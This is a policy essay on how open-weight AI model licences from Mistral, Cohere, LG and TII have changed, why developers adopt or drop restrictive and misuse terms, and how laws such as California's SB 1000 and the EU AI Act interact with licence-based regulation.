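LG's model card for EXAONE 4.0, which Hugging Face's *manturster/EXAONE-4.0-32B* page reproduces, forbids "keying in illegal information" that may induce inappropriate outputs. Most safety testing involves doing something similar, because researchers often have to ask a model for dangerous material to test whether it will produce it. Neither the card nor the licence makes an exception for safety tests.

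LG's licence also bars users from trying to derive the "underlying ideas, algorithms, or structure" of the model, except where the law allows it. Read literally, this could cover interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. LG probably didn't mean to forbid such work, because the licence expressly lets users run experiments and analyse the model's capabilities. A cautious university might still choose an Apache-licensed model to avoid having to discuss the terms with LG.

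*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that licence terms usually place little burden on academics. It used seven models under four sets of terms, and only four of the models were under Apache 2.0. The researchers evidently had to read several licences, but the restrictions didn't keep them from using the models. This is weak evidence about the burden of LG's terms, which are stricter than those of Llama or Gemma.

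Commercial safety testers face tighter restrictions, because LG's licences and Mistral's Research License exclude paid testing. A firm that a hospital hires to look for dangerous flaws in Mistral Large 2 would need Mistral's permission first, which gives Mistral a say in who examines its model. It is not known how often this has stopped a test.

Legal caution is a greater financial burden for small firms. A bank can easily afford a legal opinion costing, say, €2,000, but a two-person start-up may have to choose between paying for it, taking the risk and avoiding the model. Hosted services such as FriendliAI's reduce the problem, since a start-up can use EXAONE 4.0 there without negotiating with LG. But it then has to send its data to someone else's servers, which removes one of the main reasons for using open weights. Similarly, a design studio that pays for Flux through Invoke needs a separate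 licence from Black Forest Labs to run the model commercially on its own machines.

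## Why developers adopt restrictive licences and later drop them

A restrictive licence drives away some users, so a developer needs a reason to adopt one. Mistral and Cohere have both explained their limits on commercial use without mentioning harm prevention.

### The reasons they gave

When Mistral AI announced the Non-Production License in May 2024, it complained about partners' high-margin products and described the licence as a balance between openness and "our responsibility to grow our business". In the same announcement it promised to keep releasing other models under Apache 2.0, so it was already planning to give away one line of products and charge businesses for another.

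Mistral AI's documentation page *Model weights* listed its downloadable models and offered commercial licences for sale. It also described the models as "not tuned for safety", because Mistral wanted users to test and refine moderation themselves. If Mistral had meant its licences to prevent misuse, it would probably have trained the models for safety first.

When a user on Hugging Face's *License* page asked for a more permissive licence, Cohere replied that it had released the weights so that researchers and developers could experiment and build, "but specifically for non-commercial purposes". It said it had started from a Creative Commons text because people knew those licences and others had already used them for models. This explains the choice of text better than the decision to exclude businesses. According to VentureBeat, a company that wanted to use the earlier Command models commercially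 had to buy a licence from Cohere or pay for its API, so the exclusion protected both sources of income. Another user in the discussion asked what the acceptable use addendum was, which suggests that Cohere had not made its rules on harm very prominent.

LG AI Research moved K-EXAONE 2.0 to Apache 2.0 to encourage adoption, but its announcement doesn't explain why earlier models had stricter terms. Its agreements with FriendliAI and Nota AI suggest, but don't prove, that LG kept those models non-commercial so it could sell commercial rights. It may also have wanted to keep competitors from building on its work.

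In *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning* (Technology Innovation Institute, 2026), Faisal al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE president, links the release of Falcon H1R 7B to the national goals of economic growth and research leadership. In *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (Technology Innovation Institute, 2026), Hakim Hacid, TII's chief AI researcher, cites accessibility and collaboration. These reasons don't explain the 10 per cent royalty that TII asked for in May 2023, but they suit a publicly funded institute that can afford to give up licence income.

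### Which models became freer, and which did not

TII was the first of the four to loosen its terms. It moved Falcon-40B from the royalty licence to Apache 2.0 in 2023, and in 2024 it stopped using the hosting limit it had put on Falcon 180B.

Cohere and LG changed later and more abruptly. In May 2026 Cohere released Command A+ under Apache 2.0. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called this a first for the company, although Aya, a multilingual model from its research arm, already had that licence. LG followed on 31 July with K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion weights.

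Mistral has alternated between permissive and restrictive licences. It released its first model under Apache 2.0 in September 2023, then released Codestral and Mistral Large 2 under restrictive licences the following year. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced Mistral Large 3, then the company's most capable model, under Apache 2.0 on 2 December 2025. A week later, Mistral released Devstral 2 under a licence with a revenue limit.

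The pattern continued in 2026, when Mistral AI released models under both permissive and restrictive licences. Its *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) describes the model's Apache licence as part of a continuing commitment to open AI. A week later, Mistral released the text-to-speech model Voxtral TTS. *What Mistral AI builds*, rgb.ir's overview for Iranian users, lists its licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, the non-commercial licence that Cohere had adapted. In April, Mistral released Medium 3.5 under a Modified MIT licence that restricts companies with high revenue. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* called this a break from the licences of Large 3 and Small 4.

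| Release | Model | Licence | Who needs separate permission | Misuse clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | No |
| 9 December 2025 | Mistral Devstral 2 | Modified MIT | Companies above a revenue limit | No |
| January 2026 | TII Falcon H1R 7B | Falcon TII License | Nobody | Yes |
| 16 March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | No |
| 23 March 2026 | Mistral Voxtral TTS | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Commercial users | No |
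| 28 April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Companies above a revenue limit | No |
| May 2026 | Cohere Command A+ | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | No |
| 31 July 2026 | LG K-EXAONE 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | No |
| 4 August 2026 | Mistral Shieldstral, which detects unsafe content | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | No |
| 29 October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Companies that sell model hosting | None reported |

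A developer can also abandon a restrictive licence by keeping the weights of later versions private. Codestral was the first model released under Mistral's Non-Production License, but rgb.ir lists the current Codestral as a product whose weights Mistral doesn't publish. People can use it only through Mistral or one of its partners, which gives Mistral far more control than the old licence did.

### Mistral Large 4 and the return of the hosting rule

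Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, under a new licence on 29 October 2026. Mistral's flagship had been under Apache 2.0 for less than a year. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, anyone may use, modify, retrain and share the model, including commercially. But a company that sells "Model as a Service", directly or through an affiliate, needs a licence from Mistral for any commercial use.

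The definition of this service covers customers who reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and have meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. It excludes products that use the model for fixed functions, and services that only forward requests to a model someone else runs. An accounting program that uses Large 4 to sort receipts is therefore allowed. A writing assistant that lets customers type any prompt is harder to classify because the licence doesn't define "meaningful control", and KIberblick advises developers of such products to ask Mistral first.

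Large 4's licence is better for a large bank than Medium 3.5's, but worse for a small hosting company. The bank exceeds the revenue limit on Medium 3.5, but it can run Large 4 for its own staff without permission. A start-up with $1 million in annual revenue could sell API access to Medium 3.5, but needs Mistral's permission to do so with Large 4. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) lists that model as deprecated from 31 October and recommends Large 4 for new projects.

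Mistral has more reason than TII to keep a hosting rule, because it sells hosting itself. Large 4 is also too big for most customers' own machines. According to KIberblick, the standard version requires eight Nvidia B300 chips. A firm without such hardware has to rent access, and the licence lets Mistral decide who may sell it.

### Hosting income

There is a strong case that hosting income motivated Mistral's licence, though the company's announcements do not give this as the reason. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (August 2026) offers customers a choice of processing in Europe or the United States and a paid tier with guaranteed service. The company also plans to build up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. At the time, most of its customers still ran its models on their own systems, and Mistral hoped to sell them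 extra capacity.

Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, the pieces of words a model generates. A customer that generates ten billion a month would pay $21,000. If Large 4 were under Apache 2.0, a rival host could offer it at a lower price without paying Mistral.

Mistral's licence stops others from hosting its models, but Mistral now hosts models from other developers. Its platform has offered GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, since August, and later added a DeepSeek model. Mistral profits when other developers let anyone host their models, which may be why it understands the value of restricting hosting so well.

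Money matters to Mistral partly because it has less than its American rivals. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Dotson (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, that other laboratories had raised hundreds of billions of dollars, while Mistral had raised roughly $6 billion in three years.

Hosting income is a weaker explanation for Cohere. The company sells an API, but Command A+ runs on one Nvidia B200 chip in its most compressed form, so many customers can run it themselves. Size alone doesn't determine a model's licence, since Mistral chose Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights.

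### Competition from Chinese models

Competition from Chinese models is probably one reason developers drop restrictive licences, because a buyer who can download a strong model under a permissive licence has little reason to accept a non-commercial one. The evidence for this is indirect. LG's announcement compares K-EXAONE 2.0 with models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Microsoft, which hosts Mistral Large 3, advertises it as the strongest fully open model developed outside China. These comparisons show which rivals the sellers have in mind, but not that those rivals determined the choice of licence.

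Mistral was behind other developers when it replaced Apache 2.0 with a stricter licence for Large 4. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scores Large 4 at 26 on its general index, compared with 32 for both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a developer that falls behind has to offer better terms.

Not all Chinese developers use permissive licences. Moonshot asked only the largest products using Kimi K2.5 to credit the model, but KIberblick reports that the later Kimi K3's licence also requires companies with group revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. Two developers, one French and one Chinese, therefore tightened the terms of their leading models in the same year.

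A narrower version of the theory fits better: competition may have pushed developers to drop limits on users while leaving them free to charge hosts. Mistral's new rule does not apply to an ordinary company choosing between Large 4 and GLM for its own use, which is the kind of customer most likely to go elsewhere.

### South Korea's sovereign model programme

The Korea Times' *LG unveils 750 bil.-parameter frontier AI model K-EXAONE 2.0* reports that LG built the model for submission to the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a programme of South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT that supports models developed from scratch in the country. The ministry may therefore have insisted on a permissive licence.

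It is doubtful that the programme required Apache 2.0. LG also submitted the first K-EXAONE, which must have had different terms because LG describes Apache 2.0 as a change, so the rules could only have required it if they changed between the two rounds. The programme could still have influenced LG less directly. LG was preparing for a second assessment, which includes a public platform to evaluate how usable the models are in practice, and it should be easier to show that a model is useful if companies can adopt it freely.

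### Sales to governments

All four developers present open weights as a way for countries and institutions to control their own AI, which they call sovereign AI. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* mentions tests with state authorities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises. In South Korea, the interior and safety ministry has chosen EXAONE 4.5 to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day, and the drug safety ministry uses it to help review new medicines. VentureBeat interprets Cohere's change of licence as a bet on the same market.

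These sales explain why a developer would publish weights. They explain much less about the choice of licence, because a ministry can negotiate its own contract whatever the public terms are. Mistral, for example, makes the sovereignty argument for Large 4 as strongly as any developer, but restricts who may host the model.

The argument does apply to a developer's power to cancel a licence. In its October announcement, Mistral warned that a security team could lose access to a hosted model in the middle of an attack, or find that the provider's filters refused legitimate work. Open weights, it said, let an organisation work "under their own policies". A customer persuaded by this is paying for a model whose developer can't interfere. LG's older licence wouldn't provide that, because LG can end it at any time without giving a reason.

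European law adds another possible incentive, since it lightens some duties for models under open-source licences.

Of these explanations, only LG's wish for adoption comes from a developer's own account of why it loosened a licence. Cohere's public explanation is little more than Gomez crediting his co-founder Nick Frosst with championing the decision.

### What happened to the misuse clauses

Cohere and LG had put their rules against harmful use in the same documents as their commercial limits, and they dropped both when they adopted Apache 2.0. Cohere's ban on phishing covers Command R and Command A, but the Command A+ licence has no such ban. LG's clauses on unlawful and ethical use still apply to EXAONE 4.0, but the licence of the much larger K-EXAONE 2.0 omits them.

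Cohere's acceptable use policy now covers its weaker models but not its stronger ones. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of how well a model completes programming tasks on its own, Cohere's previous generation scored 3 per cent and Command A+ scored 25 per cent. Someone who wants help with malware would choose Command A+ for its ability alone, and would also not be bound by the policy.

Cohere and LG could have kept their misuse clauses. TII allows free commercial use of its recent Falcon models and still attaches its four-line policy. But company lawyers already know Apache 2.0, and any addition to it means another review. Cohere and LG evidently didn't think their clauses were worth the extra review. They may have concluded, as the Japanese LLM-jp project did, that people who intend harm ignore licences anyway.

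LG now offers test results as evidence on safety. K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 94.6 on two safety tests, one of which covers South Korean standards. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about hacking. Refusals can stop a casual user, but not someone who retrains the model to remove them.

### Loosening old models and tightening new ones

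A developer can loosen a model's licence after people have downloaded it. When TII moved Falcon-40B to Apache 2.0, everyone who had downloaded it under the royalty licence could use it on the new terms. Cohere could do the same for Command A at any time.

Tighter licence terms apply only to new models. The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable, so Mistral can't extend its hosting rule to Large 3. A hosting company that doesn't want to negotiate over Large 4 can keep selling Large 3 for as long as customers want it. The new rule matters only to the extent that Large 4 is better than the free alternatives, including Chinese models.

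A new licence doesn't bind copies already released under an old one. This limit is tolerable for a rule about revenue, since old models lose their commercial value quickly. It's more serious for a rule about harm, because a dangerous capability doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. If Cohere discovered next year that Command A+ was unusually good at writing ransomware, it could forbid that use in the next model's licence, but the ban wouldn't apply to existing copies of Command A+.

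KIberblick reports that since the preview of Large 4, Mistral has seen signs that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that the company plans to strengthen its safeguards over the coming months. Customers of Mistral's API will get the improvements automatically, but copies already downloaded will not change.

The hosting rule could help a little against misuse, although Mistral seems to have written it to protect income. Every company that sells access to Large 4 needs a contract with Mistral, and that contract could require the company to watch for malicious use and close accounts, as Mistral does on its own servers. That would cover attackers who can't afford eight B300 chips and have to rent the model. Attackers with the hardware could still run it privately, and according to KIberblick, the public licence only requires them to include the licence notice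 if they share the weights.

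## Building regulation on licence terms

Cohere and LG gave up their misuse clauses by choosing a different licence for their next model. A government that wants such clauses to last could require them by law. California tried this for one purpose but changed its approach after less than two months.

### California's mandated terms

California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to put a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in what their systems produce, so that a checking tool can identify which system made it and when. The duty covers pictures, video and sound but not text, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. It therefore matters for image generators and for Mistral's speech model Voxtral TTS, but not for Command A's text answers.

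People who run a model on their own machines can often switch such a mark off, so the original act tried to protect it through the licence. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* (2025) required developers that licensed their systems to include a contract term obliging licensees to keep the marking function. A developer that learned a licensee had disabled it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. These rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

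The act's licence rules fitted open weights badly. Suppose a charity in Sacramento had used Voxtral TTS to read out its newsletter and had switched off the mark. The model's Creative Commons licence has no term about marks, and Mistral can't revoke it from someone who follows its terms. The act then covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but if it had applied to Voxtral, Mistral would have had to break its own licence to obey the law. A developer using Apache 2.0 would have had the same problem, because that licence's copyright permission is irrevocable too.

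The file would have kept working on the charity's computer even after a valid revocation. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, the charity never needed Mistral's permission.

An amending law, SB 1000, replaced the licence rules on 30 September 2026 (enacted text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). A developer must now tell licensees of their duties under the act when it provides the licence. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and sharing it, including any copies and modified versions, and must report which it did. If the licensee does neither, or sends no report, the developer must inform the state's attorney general.

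The duty to stop now comes from the statute, so the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone owns the weights or that the charity accepted a contract. A developer can probably meet its own duty with a paragraph on the download page, even if the licence is Apache 2.0. *SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a June draft, explains that the sponsors wanted rules compatible with common licensing practices. That draft still put some duties in the licence terms. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that it left developers to police what happened downstream, and asked for duties that applied directly to licensees. The final version partly met this request.

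The penalties are less convincing. A violation costs $5,000, and each day counts separately for developers but not for licensees, so a developer that ignored a known breach for 30 days could owe $150,000. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) had let the state ask a court to order a licensee to stop, but SB 1000 left that provision out. Prosecutors may still have other routes, such as the unfair competition law that San Francisco used against the "nudify" websites.

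The act's main weakness is that it depends on what the developer knows. SB 1000 expressly does not require developers to monitor their licensees. If a fraudster clones voices with a copy of Voxtral from an unofficial site, Mistral can't identify them and so wouldn't have to do anything. A developer that never asks who is downloading its models will rarely have to send a notice.

From 1 January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't add the required marks. This could be more effective than any licence term, since a site such as Hugging Face can remove a page in minutes. But the software around a model often adds the mark, and the weights alone may not. If the rule is read strictly, these sites would have to remove many open image models, whereas a lenient reading would cover only versions that somebody has openly altered to avoid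 marking.

### Approving licences before release

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, published a report on open weights in 2024. Henderson and Lemley quote a passage from it suggesting that an agency could require "review and approval of model licenses" before developers release the weights. NTIA offered this as one option, alongside staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access as it learns about the risks.

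An agency with the power to approve licence terms could improve their drafting. It might have asked LG to clarify its ban on emotional harm, told Cohere to date its policy, and asked Mistral why its Research License doesn't forbid fraud. But official approval wouldn't give the weights copyright protection or bind people who never saw the licence.

The agency would also have to decide whether to approve Apache 2.0. If it did, developers who disliked conditions would choose that licence, and the review would achieve little. If it refused, it would be prohibiting permissive releases, and users would be safer only to the extent that some models stayed private. Prior review is useful because it lets the agency stop or delay a release, and testing the model would be a better basis for that decision than reading the licence.

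### A shared enforcer

To address the shortage of willing enforcers, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed in a 2023 *Science* article that licences combine ethical-use terms with copyleft. Copyleft requires anyone who shares a modified version to keep the same licence, as the GPL does for software. Developers would assign the right to enforce these licences to one trusted organisation, which would act almost like a regulator.

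An organisation set up to enforce licences would have a reason to sue that Cohere lacks. It could use one team of investigators for hundreds of models. It could also be lenient with people who report their own breaches, which a competitor's lawyers might not be.

The proposal relies heavily on intellectual property, though, and a new enforcer wouldn't give the weights copyright. Even if they had it, developers would have to give the organisation part of their ownership, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Silvers v. Sony Pictures* (2005) that someone who holds only a right to sue, and no share of the copyright itself, can't sue for infringement. That would be a large concession for a company that earns its revenue from licences.

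Participation would also be voluntary, and Cohere and LG have moved the other way. A government could encourage participation by making the shared licence a condition of public funding. South Korea, for instance, could do this through its sovereign model programme. The condition would cover only developers that want the money.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have fewer duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence. The Act doesn't require them to use one. The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which licences qualify. These aren't legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

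To qualify for the exemption, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The guidelines disqualify licences that limit the model to non-commercial or research use, ban distribution, set thresholds based on the number of users, or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. They don't list revenue thresholds, but the Commission also denies the exemption when a provider earns money through dual licensing, where academics use the model free of charge but others pay for commercial use or for use "over a certain scale". Mistral's Modified MIT licence for Devstral 2 almost certainly fits this description.

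| Licence | Likely result under the guidelines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere CC BY-NC 4.0; LG EXAONE 1.1-NC and 1.2-NC; Mistral Research | No exemption | Limits on commercial use |
| Mistral Modified MIT | Almost certainly no exemption | Companies above the revenue limit need a separate licence |
| TII Falcon 180B; Mistral Large 4 | Almost certainly no exemption | Hosting companies need a separate licence |
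| TII Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1 | Uncertain | Depends on how the Commission views TII's use policy |
| Apache 2.0 | Exemption, unless the model poses systemic risk | No limits on use |

The exemption offers a modest benefit. An exempt provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there, which would help LG and TII more than Mistral. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

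Models with systemic risk get none of this relief. The act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. EU law therefore puts the same duties on developers of the most powerful models whether they choose Apache 2.0 or a research licence.

A laboratory that moves a smaller model from a non-commercial licence to Apache 2.0 avoids some legal paperwork and can still sell optional services, such as access through its own API. The guidelines still allow a licence to include specific, safety-oriented limits on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the limits are proportionate and don't unfairly single out groups of users. Cohere's ban on fraud would probably qualify, but LG's ban on emotional harm probably wouldn't. Cohere could have allowed free commercial use of Command A+, kept a short list of forbidden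 uses and still had a good claim to the exemption.

Gating is harder to reconcile with the guidelines. Developers may verify users for safety or security, but if access requires personal data for any other purpose, the Commission treats this like charging money. Cohere's form collects contact details and records agreement to a licence, which is more than a security check. If Cohere put the same form in front of a model under Apache 2.0, it could lose the exemption. SB 1000 similarly forbids developers to demand personal information beyond what compliance with the act strictly requires. Both rules protect privacy but make it harder to collect the best evidence that a user accepted the terms.

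A licence clause that explicitly excludes use in the EU has a direct effect under EU law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer can avoid being the responsible provider by including one. If a German company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. This happens even if the clause fails to stop the company, because the law itself sets the consequence.

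### Laws against the harmful use itself

Henderson and Lemley advise governments to forbid harmful uses by statute instead of relying on companies' terms. They object that private terms discourage good-faith research, restrain competition and give companies something close to copyright in things nobody owns. They accept that unenforceable terms leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, but urge policymakers not to take the terms at face value before a court has tested them.

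A statute applies whatever model the offender used. Phishing is illegal whether the emails come from Command A or from Mixtral, whose licence has no misuse clause. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, regardless of the model used or its licence terms.

The EU also requires providers of AI systems to mark AI-generated content, from 2 December 2026 according to Mayer Brown (2026). An open-source licence does not exempt a provider, so the EU rule avoids the difficulty California met when it tried to protect such marks through contracts.

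Legislatures can also write in exceptions after a public debate, for example for journalists or safety testers, whereas LG's legal department writes its licence alone. The weakness of such laws is that, as with ordinary crime, the police have to find the offender and usually start looking only after somebody has been harmed. That may be tolerable for fake reviews but not for a biological weapon, so a state that takes that risk seriously has to act before the weights are public.

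### A rule that allows tools and forbids agents

A rule that allowed AI only as a narrow tool and forbade autonomous agents would be a harder test for licences. Under it, a model could translate a contract or suggest a line of code when a person asked, but couldn't pursue a goal over many steps without someone approving its actions. Suppose several governments adopted this rule and asked developers to put it in their licences.

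A lawyer could write a licence clause that forbids running the model in any software that lets it send messages, spend money or change files without a person approving each action. A shop owner who left a model in charge of refunds for a month would clearly be in breach. A programmer whose coding assistant runs its own tests forty times an hour might be too, although most people would consider this harmless. A company could also technically comply by paying one employee to approve every action without reviewing it.

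The same weights serve both uses, so clearer wording alone would not remove the difficulty. An agent is usually an ordinary model inside a program that carries out the model's instructions, returns the result and prompts it for the next step. A developer could train a model to be bad at such work, much as Stability AI left adult images out of its training data, but users might be able to train the skill back in.

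US courts might well accept the clause as a contract term, since running an agent isn't copying. For the same reason, copyright would add little to the clause even if it covered the weights, as it did for the ban on bots in the World of Warcraft case. So the clause would bind only people who had accepted it.

Hardly any developer would want to enforce the clause. Mistral advertises its models for agent work, and a customer who runs agents buys more of its services than one who asks occasional questions. A developer would also struggle to show a loss. When an agent runs on a private server, outsiders see only its effects, such as an email or an order, which a person could have produced. The state would have to enforce the clause instead, but it would need a statute to act against people who had never agreed to the licence, and with that statute it could win its case without the clause.

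Developers would also be able to change only some existing licences when the rule took effect. TII could add a line about agents to its online policy, and LG could post new terms for EXAONE 4.0. But Cohere couldn't add the ban to existing Command A licences, and nobody could add it to existing copies of Apache models such as Command A+, K-EXAONE 2.0 and Mistral Large 3. A government could still forbid people from running those models as agents, since a developer's permission is no defence to breaking the law.

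### When the licensor's government stays out

France is the only one of the four developers' home countries whose own law attaches consequences to the type of licence, because it applies the EU's AI Act. A ban on agents in France would probably have to come from the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, puts duties such as labelling AI-generated content directly on AI businesses. The South Korean government also sponsors domestic models and uses LG's in its ministries, so it has an interest in their wide adoption.

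Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Cohere signed Canada's 2023 voluntary code for generative AI, but a voluntary code gives a regulator little to enforce. The United Arab Emirates has the most direct influence over a licensor, because public money pays for TII's models. It might be able to change Falcon's terms by instructing the institute to do so, but an agent ban would conflict with the national goals its officials attach to Falcon.

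If the UAE stayed out, TII could publish a strong agent model under Apache 2.0, and anyone in a participating country could download it. The participating countries couldn't change TII's licence, but they could copy the EU's method for developers who exclude Europe, by making whoever brings the model into the country responsible for it. A bank in Lyon that used Falcon in customer service would then have to show that a person approved the model's actions, whatever TII's licence permitted, though a hobbyist could quietly ignore the rule.

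### Duties on hosts, cloud companies and users

Under a tool-only rule, people other than the licensor would do most of the work. The table lists what the rule would have to require of each group.

| Who | Duty under a tool-only rule | Closest existing rule | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites | Remove models made for agent work | California's duty on unmarked systems, from 2027 | People who use file-sharing networks or foreign sites |
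| Companies that run models for others | Block unsupervised actions and close accounts that evade the block | Their own usage policies | People who run the model themselves |
| Cloud companies that rent out chips | Identify customers who rent enough to run the largest models | None of the laws above | Users of small models and owners of hardware |
| Businesses that use AI | Have a person approve each action | The EU's duties on a company that uses a model whose developer excluded the EU | Firms that conceal their agents |
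| Private users | The same | None of the laws above | Nearly everyone who is discreet |

Companies that run models for others are the best place to apply such a rule because they see the requests. When a model works as an agent, these usually include a list of software it may operate, followed by a long series of results. A cloud company that only rents out machines normally knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but not what runs on them. Inspecting its customers' machines would expose confidential data belonging to people who have nothing to do with agents.

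Strict rules for hosts would push some users to run models on their own hardware. This would matter less for Mistral Large 4, which most customers can't run themselves, than for the many smaller models that need only one chip. The rules would therefore reach fewer users as small models became better at agent work.

People who modify models would need rules too. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model normally becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. Turning a chatbot into an agent, or removing its refusals, takes far less. The Commission chose this threshold so that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't bring heavy obligations. A tool-only rule would have to depend on what the modified model can do, which is harder to measure, and it would affect many more people.

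### Licences as a supplement

Licences can still support a law that does not depend on them. The download is one of the few times a developer can address everyone who gets the model directly from it, and SB 1000 now uses the grant of the licence to notify people of their legal duties. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists this notice first among the new rules for licensees. If the notice also stayed in the licence file, a company's scanner could show it to an engineer who had never heard of the law. A user who had clicked past it would find it harder to plead ignorance in court.

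The case for building regulation on licence terms is strongest for hosting. Mistral licenses the companies that sell access to Large 4, so it knows who they are. A state could require these licences to include its rules on monitoring and human approval, and could ask Mistral for the list of hosts. Mistral would have a commercial reason to look for unlicensed hosts, and its search would also find companies that had skipped the safety rules. This wouldn't work for Command A+ or Mistral Large 3, which anyone may host without asking, unless the state licensed hosts itself.

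A clause that supports a law should repeat the law's prohibition word for word and add nothing. If each developer added its own version, users would again face differing terms, such as LG's ban on emotional harm and TII's protection of all living beings. A short, standard text would also be easier to keep when people copy the model, and a precise ban is more likely to meet the Commission's test of proportionality. The ban would need an exception for safety researchers, who have to run a model unsupervised in a closed test environment to find out what it does when nobody is approving its actions.
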